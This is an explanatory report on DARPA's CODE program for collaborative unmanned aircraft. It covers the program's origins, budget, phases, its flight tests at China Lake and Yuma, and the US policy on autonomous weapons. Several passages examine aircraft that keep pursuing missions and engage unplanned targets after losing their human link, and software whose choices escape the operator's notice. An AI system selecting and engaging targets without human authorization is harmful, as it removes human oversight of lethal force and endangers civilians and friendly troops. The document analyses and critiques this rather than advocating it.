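# DARPA's CODE program, 2014–2019: origins, goals, phases and cost

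## What problem was CODE started to solve, and where did it come from?

Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) was a research program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that ran from 2014 to 2019. It developed software that let a group of unmanned aircraft work together under one person's supervision, even when an enemy jammed their radio links and satellite navigation. In March 2019, a month after a final demonstration in the Arizona desert, DARPA (2019) announced that the Naval Air Systems Command, which develops and supports the US Navy's aircraft, would take over the software.

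### How DARPA starts a program

DARPA pays for high-risk military research. Its purpose is "creating and preventing technological surprise", according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Former Program Manager Returns to DARPA to Lead Tactical Technology Office* (2013), a copy of a DARPA release. This means the United States should have new weapons and sensors first, rather than learn about them when an enemy uses them. CODE belonged to one of DARPA's several technical offices, the Tactical Technology Office, which DARPA (2014) described as investing in platforms, weapons, integrated systems and their critical components. A platform is whatever carries the equipment, such as an aircraft or a ship.

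Each program has a program manager, who frames the problem, puts it to industry, judges with colleagues which proposals to fund, and looks for a part of the armed forces that will take over the result. According to DARPA's staff page, an office director works with program managers to develop new programs and pass on their products.

DARPA usually funds research after a public solicitation. In a later call from the same office, it said it often selects research through broad agency announcements. In these, the agency describes a problem and its goals and leaves the solution to the bidders. Companies, universities and laboratories send in proposals, and DARPA can fund several at once through contracts, grants or other agreements.

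The "denied environment" in CODE's name is a place where an enemy blocks or degrades radio links, satellite navigation or access to the airspace. *Tactical Technology* (2014), a DARPA budget document that covers a related program, lists causes besides jamming: cyberattacks, attacks on satellites, and the need for forces to limit their own radio emissions when facing strong air defenses. An aircraft can therefore lose contact with its operator even when no enemy is transmitting.

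### What DARPA thought was wrong with the existing aircraft

In January 2015, nine months after the program's launch, DARPA issued *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)*, a special notice inviting outside experts to two technical meetings. In it, DARPA acknowledged that unmanned aircraft had proved their worth over 25 years, in missions from surveillance to strike. But it argued that most of them would be poorly suited to future wars, in which it expected more dangerous threats, a fight over the radio spectrum, and moving targets. Its criticisms also covered cruise missiles and decoys, which it counted as unmanned aircraft.

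Missiles lacked the flexibility to adapt to new situations, and drones could adapt only through their human operators. Using traditional methods to make either harder to shoot down would be "expensive or impossible". Each aircraft near the front relied on distant strategic assets, rather than on neighboring aircraft, to navigate, find targets beyond its own sensors and communicate. The drones also needed large crews, which DARPA considered expensive and too slow for a fast-changing fight. *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015), a DARPA press release from the same month, describes such a crew as a dedicated pilot and a sensor operator in constant control, plus a large number of analysts, all working through telemetry (the stream of data that an aircraft radios home).

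Neither document includes an estimate of how many aircraft DARPA expected to lose, what a more survivable one would cost, or how large a crew was too large. DARPA was also looking for partners, so it had good reason to make the old equipment look bad. Its diagnosis therefore needs support from other sources, and they provide some.

### Why a constant radio link becomes a weakness

A remotely flown aircraft's reliance on ground operators and satellites matters most when someone jams its signals. The aircraft sends pictures and readings to people on the ground, who interpret them and send back commands. A jammer can disrupt this link without damaging the aircraft, by transmitting noise on the same frequencies so that the receiver can no longer pick out the real signal. Satellite navigation is even easier to jam because its signals are very faint by the time they arrive.

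Cutting a drone's communications link separates it from its pilot, sensor operator and analysts. Before CODE, the aircraft could then do little on its own. DARPA explained in 2019 that an aircraft that lost contact reverted to its last programmed mission. That may be enough for photographing a bridge, but it doesn't help against a missile launcher that has moved since the mission was programmed. Buying more aircraft of the same kind would not solve the problem, since each one adds another link to jam and another crew to pay.

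DARPA also worked on the link itself. In December 2013 it asked for proposals for jam-resistant and hard-to-detect radios, according to *DARPA issues solicitation for C2E electronic warfare program for jam-resistant stealthy communications* (2014), a trade-press article in Military & Aerospace Electronics. CODE instead tried to make the aircraft need the link less.

### What the Pentagon's advisers believed in 2012

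The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the secretary of defense independent advice, had looked at the same aircraft in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), two and a half years before the CODE notice. The board's opinions are not official Pentagon policy, but the report gives a fair picture of what senior advisers thought at the time.

Their main conclusion was that the armed forces made too little use of autonomy, by which they meant a system's ability to act automatically or, within programmed limits, to govern itself. The services underused even proven functions, such as automatic takeoff and landing or returning to base after loss of contact, and used them inconsistently across vehicle types.

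The board traced much of the trouble to haste. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had rushed prototypes into service that engineers had designed as remotely operated demonstrators, with little thought about which decisions a computer might take over. Troops then used them for jobs that nobody had planned. The board called the systems "brittle" because they coped badly with new situations, and the services made up for this by adding people. The Air Force had made the same complaint about crews before DARPA did, declaring by 2012 that manning its unmanned platforms was its most critical staffing problem.

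The board also said that most experience so far had come in "benign threat environments with unchallenged air superiority", and it told program managers to consider jamming, cyberattack and physical threats. Its own example of success depended heavily on those benign conditions. Air Force crews in the continental United States flew aircraft in different theaters overseas and switched between them as weather and missions required. This kept people out of the war zone, but it works only as long as the long-distance link does.

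The board's view of aircraft teams was close to CODE's premise. It argued that many cheap vehicles could replace one expensive stealthy one, because some would get through even if the enemy destroyed or distracted others. It said software could coordinate the vehicles without always needing a network, so they could be used where communications fail. The board also urged each service to start at least one open software project, preferably for an existing vehicle, that separated the autonomy software from the vehicle.

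The board's report also warned that nobody had tools to predict whether a loosely coordinated group would behave correctly, or what it would do if its surroundings changed radically. It added that robots with a shared task might get in each other's way, and that researchers relied on simulation because capable vehicles and field trials cost too much. DARPA did not mention the board in its January 2015 notice, so the overlap does not prove that the report led to CODE, but the diagnosis was widely shared by then.

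### One budget line, two programs

The written record of CODE starts in April 2013, when DARPA proposed a new effort called Manned-Unmanned Collaborative Autonomy. The proposal appeared in *Tactical Technology* (2013), one of the budget books DARPA uses each year to justify its spending to Congress. That book covers program element 0602702E, a numbered budget category. Within it, DARPA placed the effort in project TT-13, which paid for networked warfare technology. DARPA listed no money for the effort in fiscal years 2012 and 2013 and asked for $5.0 million for fiscal year 2014, which began in October 2013.

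This effort was meant to reduce the human attention that unmanned machines required. DARPA wrote that most supposedly autonomous machines, from bomb-disposal robots to sophisticated drones, in fact had one or more humans "in the loop" for every machine. A soldier who has to direct a robot cannot do the rest of the job properly, so the robot adds little to the force. DARPA wanted to put the human "on the loop" instead, with one operator watching over several machines that carried out a mission with minimal guidance. Its description covered air, ground and coastal waters but did not mention jamming. DARPA meant to build on its earlier unmanned combat aircraft efforts, which had tried out a pilot on the loop in simulation. For 2014 it planned to develop an architecture and some underlying technologies, such as mission planning from a commander's intent, where the commander states the desired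 result and the software works out the steps.

A year later, in the March 2014 edition of the book, DARPA listed the effort under a new name, Distributed Battle Management, and noted the former one. It listed $5.0 million for 2014 and $12.024 million for 2015. The aim was now to command teams of manned and unmanned aircraft where communications are limited and the enemy is shooting some of the aircraft down. DARPA had already opened the program to bidders in February, calling for software that would help pilots and battle managers make decisions (DARPA, 2014). Its program manager, Craig Lawrence, wanted to get beyond planning algorithms that "assume assured communications".

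CODE appeared the same month in a separate book, which covers element 0603286E. DARPA's *Advanced Aerospace Systems* (2014) described CODE as "an outgrowth of the Manned-Unmanned Collaborative Autonomy program". DARPA's *Advanced Aerospace Systems* (2013) had no entry for CODE. So between April 2013 and March 2014, DARPA turned one planned effort into two programs, Lawrence's for the people who direct a battle and CODE for the software on the unmanned aircraft.

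CODE was an "outgrowth" of its predecessor mainly in that it took over an idea. The predecessor had no money before October 2013, so it can have produced little by the time CODE had its own entry five months later. DARPA also changed the idea considerably. It dropped the ground and the coastal waters and kept the aircraft. It moved the work from applied research ("6.2" in Pentagon shorthand) to advanced technology development ("6.3"), the category for building and demonstrating things. It also made the denied environment central, and its stated goals now included less reliance on space assets for navigation and communication.

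The March 2014 entry is not entirely consistent. DARPA began it by proposing to spread sensing, communication and other functions over "small platforms", but ended it with a focus on "legacy air assets", meaning aircraft already in service, which need not be small. By the time DARPA approached industry, it was emphasizing existing aircraft.

### The launch and the two program managers

DARPA briefed industry on CODE in Arlington, Virginia, on 11 April 2014. The event had room for 150 people, with at most two from each organization, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA readies program to enable unmanned aircraft to share information* (2014). The morning session was unclassified but open only to US citizens and permanent residents. The afternoon session covered the specific capabilities DARPA wanted and required a secret clearance, so the public documents contain only part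 of what bidders heard. The magazine's article, published on 21 March, includes the complaint that most current aircraft are not suited to future conflicts, in nearly the same words as the January 2015 notice, so DARPA had identified the problem before it had any contractors.

The formal solicitation, DARPA-BAA-14-33, followed on 25 April. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014) lists four areas in which DARPA wanted ideas: autonomy for individual aircraft, autonomy for teams of aircraft, an interface for the mission commander, and an open architecture, which is a software framework with published interfaces that lets modules from different makers work together. Short abstracts were due on 2 May, a week after the solicitation, and full proposals on 10 June. The work was planned in three phases.

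The program manager was Jean-Charles Ledé, who joined DARPA in July 2013, between the two budget books. No public document credits him with the idea, but the timing is consistent with it being his, and DARPA listed cooperative systems and operations in denied environments among his interests. According to a Potomac Officers Club profile, he worked at Aurora Flight Sciences, an aircraft developer, from 1993 to 2010, and was then in charge of autonomous and unmanned systems at Raytheon Missile Systems until 2013. In the January 2015 press release, he compared CODE's aircraft to wolves, which hunt in packs with little communication. He also led DARPA's Fast Lightweight Autonomy program, in which small quadcopters had to find their way through unfamiliar surroundings without GPS or any other outside help.

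By January 2018 Ledé was also acting deputy director of the Tactical Technology Office, according to DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018). That July he left for the Air Force Research Laboratory, where he advised the commander on autonomy, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Jean Charles Ledé*. Scott Wierzbanowski took over CODE. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018), released that November, names him as program manager, and he still held the post at the closing demonstration. In the same release, Ledé spoke for the Air Force laboratory, which had kept in touch with DARPA about the program, and described how easily the software could move from one vehicle to another.

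## What was one person meant to control, and what happened when the link was lost?

In a January 2015 press release, DARPA said it wanted one person to command six or more unmanned aircraft at once. Each aircraft had previously needed a pilot and a sensor operator, so CODE would reduce the number of operators for six aircraft from twelve to one.

The comparison leaves out the analysts because DARPA did not say how many CODE would still need. Six vehicles was not a fixed limit. DARPA's web page for the program, *CODE*, gives no number and describes one commander directing every unmanned vehicle that a mission requires.

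One person can't do twelve people's jobs at once, so the plan depended on the aircraft flying themselves, interpreting much of their own sensor data, and dividing the tasks among themselves. The commander would still decide what the mission was for and which of the team's proposals to accept.

### Four areas of research

The April 2014 solicitation split this work into four areas, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. One was the autonomy of individual aircraft, each of which had to manage its own equipment and flight path, both in routine conditions and when something went wrong. In its May 2017 budget book, DARPA listed functions this had come to include, such as mission planning, real-time onboard processing of sensor data, and "contingency management", which means coping with failures and surprises. Without such functions, every aircraft in a team would still need its own pilot.

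CODE also worked on the commander's interface, which had to show the state of a whole team of aircraft and its mission, rather than of a single aircraft as a pilot's display does. It also had to let the commander set new objectives during the flight and instruct several aircraft at once.

For team autonomy, DARPA wanted the aircraft to maintain a shared picture of their surroundings and use it to plan together. The plans were meant to use each aircraft's strengths, because DARPA expected the teams to be mixed. One aircraft might carry a long-range sensor and another a different payload, and the commander would pick the combination that suited the mission. DARPA contrasted this with relying on one aircraft that carries everything, whose loss could be catastrophic. A mixed team is less vulnerable only if it has some duplication, since a team with a single long-range sensor can lose it just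 as easily.

The last area was the open architecture, which would let a firm with a better search algorithm supply it without building a whole system. In its January 2015 notice, DARPA said it also wanted the program's results to be easier to move elsewhere. According to DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps* (2016), the Army and Navy used one pair of emerging standards and the Air Force another, and the program's developers built on both. To test whether outsiders could use the published interface, DARPA planned for fiscal year 2018 to plug in a module developed independently using only a published software toolkit.

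### How the aircraft share the work

Collaborative autonomy requires the aircraft to share information. DARPA's 2017 budget book mentions "terse communication protocols" and low-bandwidth sensor fusion, which combines observations from several sensors into one estimate without sending much data. In general, each aircraft processes its images on board and sends a short message instead of video, which would fill the radio channel. The message gives the object's likely identity, its location, the time of the sighting and a confidence estimate. The other aircraft merge this with their own observations. Short messages can still get through when jamming has severely slowed a link, and they give an enemy less to detect.

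But the receiver gets a conclusion without the picture behind it. If one aircraft misidentifies a bus as a missile launcher, a message of a few words gives the other aircraft or the commander little chance to catch the error. A second look from another angle or with a different type of sensor can reveal it, and DARPA's notice listed such looks among the services aircraft could provide to each other. DARPA's releases include no error rates, so it is unclear how well this worked.

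Once the aircraft have a common picture of the situation, they can divide up the tasks. The 2016 release describes them as "negotiating assignments" but does not explain the method. In a common robotics approach, each machine estimates how well placed it is for a task, given its position, fuel and sensors, and the group gives the task to the best candidate. When the enemy shoots an aircraft down, the rest have to take over its work. DARPA's budget book describes reassigning targets by priority to make up for such losses, so any tasks the smaller team leaves undone should be the least important. The aircraft could also recruit nearby friendly aircraft equipped with CODE.

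All this depends on the aircraft having roughly the same information. If jamming splits a team in two, each half may treat the other as lost and take over its tasks, and both may head for the same place. The Defense Science Board had warned about this kind of interference between aircraft.

The aircraft could also help each other navigate. Without satellite signals, an aircraft can estimate its position from its own measured movements, but small errors add up the longer it flies. A nearby aircraft with a more accurate estimate of its own position can share it, and if the two can also measure the distance between them, the first can correct its estimate. At least one aircraft in the team still needs a reasonably good position estimate for this to help much. DARPA named collaborative navigation without GPS as one of the program's leading capabilities, but did not publish how CODE's version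 worked.

### "Group 1 search this area"

The most concrete public example of what the commander would do comes from DARPA's 2016 release, which describes a prototype interface that combines a map display with spoken commands.

Suppose six aircraft are each watching a different stretch of coast, and the commander wants to search an island. The commander circles two aircraft on the display and says "This is Group 1", then circles the island and says "Group 1 search this area". The software makes the two aircraft into a sub-team, divides the island between them, and gives their stretches of coast to the other four aircraft. DARPA's researchers were working on how to display the plan, including its possible effects on the rest of the mission. In this case the display would need to show that each stretch of coast gets less attention because four aircraft now cover all six. The software either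 carries out the plan at once or waits for the commander's approval, depending on rules set before the mission.

The commander has chosen which aircraft to send and where. The software has made every other choice, including how to cover the coast with fewer aircraft. That choice has a drawback that is easy to miss, because someone who sees only that Group 1 has started its search may not realize what the mission has given up. The commander's approval is therefore a meaningful check only if the display shows the consequences and the commander has time to read them. There may not be time when six or more aircraft are producing proposals in a fast-moving fight, and the obvious remedy is to let more plans go ahead without waiting for approval.

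### From approving each action to setting rules

DARPA's descriptions of the human role changed during the program. In January 2015, DARPA said the aircraft would recommend team actions to the mission commander, who would approve them, disapprove them or tell the team to collect more data. By June 2016, approval had become configurable, as in the Group 1 example, where pre-set rules determine whether the software waits for it.

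The example in the 2016 text is about a search, so it should not be read as permission for the aircraft to fire without a person's approval. A commander could reasonably let the software rearrange a search on its own while insisting on approving every use of force. DARPA's plans for 2018 also suggest that a person would approve attacks. According to the May 2017 budget book, a single commander was to add new objectives, change flight restrictions and "provide authorization to engage simulated targets".

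In November 2018, DARPA reported on a test series in Arizona in which real and simulated aircraft lost both communications and GPS for extended periods. At first the aircraft worked with a supervising mission commander. When communications were degraded or cut off, they followed the mission plan's intent and pursued its objectives "without live human direction". Unlike earlier aircraft that lost contact, they could continue to adapt as the situation changed.

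The same release says that the aircraft engaged both pre-planned and "pop-up" targets in scenarios without communications or GPS. A pop-up target appears during the mission, so nobody could have named it in the plan. The release does not state who authorized the engagements while the aircraft were out of contact, or whether anyone did. The commander may have approved a type of target beforehand, or given approval when a message got through. The test may also have had no approval step once the link was gone, since DARPA had planned for simulated targets and nobody would be hurt. The 2015 and 2016 releases do not resolve this either.

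These press releases and budget summaries describe an ambition in 2015, a prototype interface in 2016 and a flight test in 2018, so they don't prove that DARPA loosened human control over time. Relying on human approval was a problem from the start, because a commander can approve or disapprove a recommendation only if it arrives and the answer gets back. DARPA started CODE because it expected an enemy to cut that link, but its 2015 description of human approval did not explain what would happen then.

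### What a commander can approve in advance

An aircraft that is completely cut off has only the human approval that someone gave earlier. This is enough for many actions. A commander can decide before takeoff that the aircraft may change course, relay messages for each other or rearrange a search, because a mistake in these usually means lost time or a lost aircraft. A commander can also approve in advance an attack on a particular fixed target, such as a radar station that people have identified from earlier pictures, as armed forces have long done with cruise missiles.

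A moving or unexpected target is harder. The commander can approve a category in advance, such as any mobile missile launcher found in a certain valley between noon and two o'clock. The commander has then judged that launchers there are legitimate targets, but the software has to determine alone whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher and not a bus.

Advance approval also cannot account for anything that happens after the link is lost. Civilians may gather next to the launcher, friendly troops may enter the valley, or the two sides may agree to a ceasefire. An operator with a working link could call off the attack, but without one the aircraft will do so only if someone foresaw the problem and the software can recognize it. Tight limits on time and area reduce the danger, because less can change in two hours than in two days, but they also reduce the military value of aircraft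 that DARPA built to adapt to surprises.

### Russell's objection

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned about CODE in Nature in May 2015, four months after DARPA's press release. He wrote that CODE and DARPA's Fast Lightweight Autonomy program were signs of planned uses of lethal autonomous weapons. He noted that CODE's teams of aircraft were supposed to carry out every step of a strike where jamming made contact with a human commander impossible.

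His inference does not require a secret plan. If aircraft on a strike mission lose contact, they can either hold fire or attack without a new human decision. Holding fire would often defeat the purpose of the mission. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes operations with degraded or denied communications as the expected military use of lethal autonomous weapons, which is very close to DARPA's reason for starting CODE.

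DARPA's releases partly answer Russell's objection. In them, DARPA always puts a single human commander in charge and says that the aircraft would engage targets "under established rules of engagement", the orders that tell armed forces when and against whom they may use force. But this phrase means only that the aircraft must comply with the rules. It leaves open whether a person or a computer applies them to a particular target, which is the question Russell raised.

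### What Directive 3000.09 required

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, dates from November 2012, before CODE began, and was revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require a person to control it by hand. The US government said in 2018 that "appropriate" was a flexible term whose meaning could differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

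The directive's definitions depend on who chooses the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". It counts as human-supervised if people can watch it and stop an engagement.

By these definitions, the CODE software could fall into different categories during a single flight. An armed aircraft that lost contact and then hit a radar station chosen by its commander would be acting as a semi-autonomous weapon. If it then found and attacked a missile launcher nobody had selected, it would be acting as an autonomous weapon. It would not count as human-supervised, because nobody could stop it.

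The Pentagon's 2012 directive had addressed lost contact. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive listed "communications degradation" among the possible causes of failures that lead to unintended engagements. The directive also required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to make sure that, if communications failed, the weapons would not choose and attack targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. For weapons in this category, the Pentagon had therefore prohibited the case that worried Russell.

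US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service points out, contrary to many news reports. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve them before formal development and again before the forces receive them. Testers must also show that a weapon completes its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off or get more input from an operator. An aircraft without a link cannot get that input, so it would have to break off.

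CODE was research with simulated targets, and the directive exempts unarmed platforms, so the review would have become relevant only if one of the services turned the software into a weapon. The current *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires the senior review for an autonomous weapon even if it is a modification of an existing weapon that was not autonomous. This rule is relevant to CODE because DARPA wanted to install it in existing aircraft. A large enough change to an approved weapon's algorithms also requires a new review, which could make an open architecture less convenient, since its modules are meant to be easy to replace.

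It is doubtful that the review offered much protection in practice. In 2019, the year CODE ended, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The outlet reasoned that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or officials had waived it, which the deputy secretary of defense may do in cases of "urgent military need". The directive counters the claim that the Pentagon had no rules for such weapons, but it answers Russell less well because it allows the weapons he feared if the required officials agree.

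### The directive in 2026

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of artificial intelligence and for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to have become public by early December, which would leave the 2023 text in force.

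The short deadline worried Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran. He warned in a letter to the defense secretary that weaker safeguards and reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian casualties, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He added that an adversary might cause such incidents by manipulating systems the Pentagon had fielded hastily.

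Some in Congress want to turn the policy into law, which the Pentagon could not revise on its own. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write into law the existing review process and the requirement for appropriate human judgment. It would also require that human operators can supervise a weapon and intervene or end its operation, and that fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control. An aircraft that continues a strike after losing its link would have trouble meeting those conditions. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. When Liang wrote, in the summer of 2026, it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would survive.

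## What was each of the three phases meant to do, and what did it do?

DARPA planned CODE in three phases, from paper studies to a full mission with real aircraft. The planned dates and work in the table come from the April 2014 solicitation, as reported by Military & Aerospace Electronics. The last column comes from DARPA's later releases.

| Phase | Planned dates | Planned work | What happened |
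|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late 2014 to early 2016 | System analysis, architecture, design and critical technologies | Tests in simulation; about 20 behaviors selected by June 2016 |
| 2 | "Early 2017" (probably 2016) to mid-2017 | Detailed design and demonstrations in flight | Contracts for Lockheed Martin and Raytheon by June 2016; flights at China Lake, reported in January 2018 |
| 3 | Mid-2017 to the end of 2018 | Full mission capability, in three series of flight tests | Raytheon alone, announced in January 2018; one test series at Yuma reported in November 2018, another flown in February 2019 |

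The magazine's starting date for Phase 2 is probably a misprint, because DARPA had awarded the Phase 2 contracts by June 2016. The printed date would also leave a gap of about a year after Phase 1, and then only a few months for detailed design and flight demonstrations. If Phase 2 started in early 2016, it came directly after Phase 1 and lasted more than a year.

By that reading, CODE stayed fairly close to its schedule. DARPA announced the Phase 3 contractor about half a year after the planned start and held the final demonstration about two months after the planned end.

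### Phase 1: two tracks and a simulation

DARPA divided the Phase 1 contractors into two tracks. The system integrators, in Track A, each worked on a complete CODE system, while the technology developers worked on supporting technologies. DARPA could later pair a small specialist company with an integrator.

Lockheed Martin and Raytheon were integrators, and six smaller companies had technology contracts. At least one other company, the large defense and technology firm Leidos, also took part. An Air Force contracting office, acting for DARPA, awarded it a $4.2 million CODE contract on 25 November 2014. The award notice does not include the track, but the amount suggests an integrator's role. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported $7.4 million for Lockheed Martin's Phase 2 work and $11.7 million in total. If that total was for Lockheed Martin's contract, about $4.3 million was for Phase 1,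 nearly the same as Leidos received. DARPA may therefore have started with three candidates to build the whole system. It did not include Leidos among the eight companies it named for Phase 2.

DARPA also sought outside ideas. In a January 2015 notice, it invited companies, universities and laboratories to two meetings in the Arlington area in the first week of March, at their own expense. At the one-day Open Architecture Meeting, the group designing CODE's software framework was to present its plan and ask for criticism. The group was working out, among other things, what information the aircraft needed to exchange at different levels of collaboration. DARPA admitted at most two people from each organization, and they had to be US persons representing US entities because export rules cover technical information about unmanned aircraft.

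At the Technical Interchange Meeting, each presenter had ten minutes to pitch a technology to the integrators and DARPA's staff, and five more for questions. Interested integrators could then invite the presenter to a private conversation. DARPA selected the presenters from one-page summaries and warned that mature ideas, already tested in a relevant setting, were more likely to attract interest for Phases 2 and 3. Favoring mature ideas made sense because DARPA wanted flights within about two years, but it fitted poorly with the agency's request for "revolutionary approaches" in the same notice.

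It is unclear whether the meetings brought in anything new. The six companies that supported the integrators in Phase 2 all had Phase 1 contracts, so none of them got its place through a ten-minute presentation.

The tests that DARPA reported from Phase 1 took place entirely on computers. According to DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment*, a version of the program's web page archived in October 2016, the plan was to develop concepts for strike missions, check them through detailed modeling and simulation, and then fly the most promising capabilities. Simulation lets engineers discard bad ideas without crashing an aircraft or modifying one.

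In DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps* (2016), Ledé said that Phase 1 had demonstrated the "potential value" of collaborative autonomy in simulation. The two integrators' teams had selected about 20 behaviors for the aircraft to perform on their own or together, and had helped draft plans for using them in future operational systems. DARPA did not publish any figures from the simulations, so outsiders cannot tell how much better a team performed than the same aircraft flown separately, which was the main thing a simulation could have established at this stage.

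DARPA did not list the 20 behaviors in that release either. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017), the budget book from May of that year, lists eight "current leading capabilities", including formation flight and relaying messages. DARPA had begun selecting algorithms for these in fiscal year 2016. It had tested algorithms in simulations that did not run in real time. It had also run the first release of the collaboration software in real time, where plans have to be ready before the aircraft needs them.

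### Phase 2: two teams at China Lake

DARPA kept both Lockheed Martin and Raytheon for Phase 2, announcing the contracts in June 2016. The work went to the companies' missile businesses, in Orlando and Tucson, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, Raytheon tackle DARPA project to enable cooperating UAVs*. This fits the program's aims, since DARPA counted cruise missiles among the unmanned aircraft it wanted to improve.

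The supporting companies were Daniel H. Wagner Associates, Scientific Systems Company, Smart Information Flow Technologies, Soar Technology, SRI International and Vencore Labs. DARPA wrote only that they would work with the two integrators "in various ways", so their individual contributions are unknown.

Paying two teams to solve the same problem let DARPA compare them before committing to one. It had already decided that only one team would take part in any Phase 3. In Phase 2, it planned to build some of the 20 behaviors into two open architectures and fly them on one or two real aircraft and several virtual ones.

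A virtual aircraft is a simulated one that takes part in the same test as the real aircraft. It can exchange messages with them, and their software treats it as another member of the team. Researchers can therefore test a larger team than they can afford to launch and recover.

Before the flights, DARPA planned "hardware in the loop" tests, in which engineers connect the real mission computer, radio network and sensors to a simulated aircraft. These tests can reveal an overloaded processor or a badly timed message while the equipment is still on a bench.

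For the flights, DARPA used the RQ-23 Tigershark, a small propeller-driven aircraft, as a stand-in for the larger aircraft DARPA had in mind. The modified Tigershark had a mission computer and a mesh-network radio. In a mesh network, each radio can pass on messages for the others, so two aircraft out of range of each other can communicate through a third. The CODE equipment controlled the Tigershark's direction, altitude, speed and sensors.

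Both teams flew at Naval Air Weapons Station China Lake, in the California desert. In January 2018 DARPA reported "numerous flight tests" but did not give their dates or the number of flights or aircraft. Its May 2017 budget book included a plan for two real and four virtual Tigersharks. The main purpose was to verify that basic, limited functions of the first software release worked in flight.

The reported results fit this modest aim. DARPA wrote that the flights had validated the open architecture and the framework for supporting tests. Ledé said the flights had exceeded their objectives "to stand up the infrastructure" and had shown promising progress toward CODE's "future collaborative autonomy capabilities." A year and a half after the Phase 2 announcement, DARPA could test the software on aircraft, but its program manager still described teamwork between them as a future capability.

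Testing the connections first was reasonable. If two aircraft search the same valley by mistake, the cause may be the planning software, the radio or the connection to the autopilot. Engineers who have already tested the connections can find the error much faster. The China Lake flights are still weak evidence that collaborative autonomy works, and DARPA did not present them as more than a step toward it.

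DARPA chose Raytheon alone to complete the software in Phase 3. It announced the choice without giving its reasons or comparing the two teams' results. It also did not say what part Ledé, who had worked at Raytheon Missile Systems until 2013, played in the selection.

### Phase 3: two test series at Yuma

DARPA's goal for Phase 3, set out in its 2016 release, was for up to six real aircraft to work with simulated ones under one person's command, searching for, identifying and engaging targets against "an active, unpredictable adversary".

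In May 2017 DARPA expected to hold the final demonstration, or capstone, in fiscal year 2018, which ended in September 2018. By February 2018 it had moved the capstone to fiscal year 2019, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018). The new plan also described the mission's difficulty more specifically, with several unexpected events and only limited advance knowledge of the positions and tactics of the red team, the testers who play the enemy. If engineers know where every simulated radar will be, they can prepare their software for those places, and a successful run then proves little about the software's ability to adapt.

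The first Yuma series that DARPA reported lasted three weeks and combined ground and flight tests at Yuma Proving Ground, an Army range in Arizona. Up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft acted as strike aircraft. A human commander gave them objectives, and they had to navigate and to search for, locate and engage targets. A simulated integrated air defense system, in which radars and missile launchers share information, protected the targets. DARPA did not specify in its November 2018 announcement how long the aircraft had worked without communications and GPS.

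The maximum team size had grown from the six aircraft planned for the first flights at China Lake to 30, although 24 of the 30 were simulated. DARPA could now also report on how the team behaved, whereas ten months earlier it had reported mainly on the infrastructure.

The February 2018 budget book included plans to demonstrate collaborative jamming and battle damage assessment (checking what an attack has achieved), but DARPA mentioned neither in its account of the Yuma tests. It did report that the software now contained algorithms from third parties, which supports its claim to an open architecture. However, it did not say whether these third parties had worked only from the published toolkit, as planned, or had needed Raytheon's help.

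The capstone test followed in February 2019. Six Tigersharks carrying a range of sensors took off one by one. A mission team in a small operations center beside the runway tracked them and up to 14 virtual aircraft on a map. Raytheon supplied the autonomy software, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory supplied the White Force Network, which simulates threats and their effects. In four runs, the team tested the Tigersharks against a changing mix of simulated targets, threats and countermeasures. DARPA reported that the aircraft succeeded even without communications or GPS.

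The capstone was smaller than the earlier series, with at most 20 aircraft instead of 30, though the number of real aircraft was the same. Its extra difficulty should have come from surprise. DARPA did not report how much the participants knew about the red team beforehand, so it is unclear whether the aircraft faced the unpredictable adversary DARPA had promised in 2016.

DARPA also did not report how many people were on the mission team in the operations center or what each of them did, which makes it harder to judge CODE's promise of one commander for many aircraft. Some were probably there to run the simulation and keep the flights safe, and a military unit would not need them. But the published account does not include enough detail to work out how many people a CODE team would need in service.

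DARPA's 2014 plan included three series of flight tests in Phase 3, but its press releases cover only two. DARPA may have flown a third without announcing it or decided that two were enough.

### Simulated enemies and slow aircraft

The virtual targets limited what the capstone flights could test. A camera cannot see a target that exists only on a computer, so the simulation presumably had to give the software the detections that the sensors would have made. Such a test can show whether the aircraft share a detection, agree on which should respond and change their plans, but not whether they would recognize a real missile launcher under a camouflage net or mistake a bus for one. This was an important gap because CODE relied on aircraft interpreting their own sensor data.

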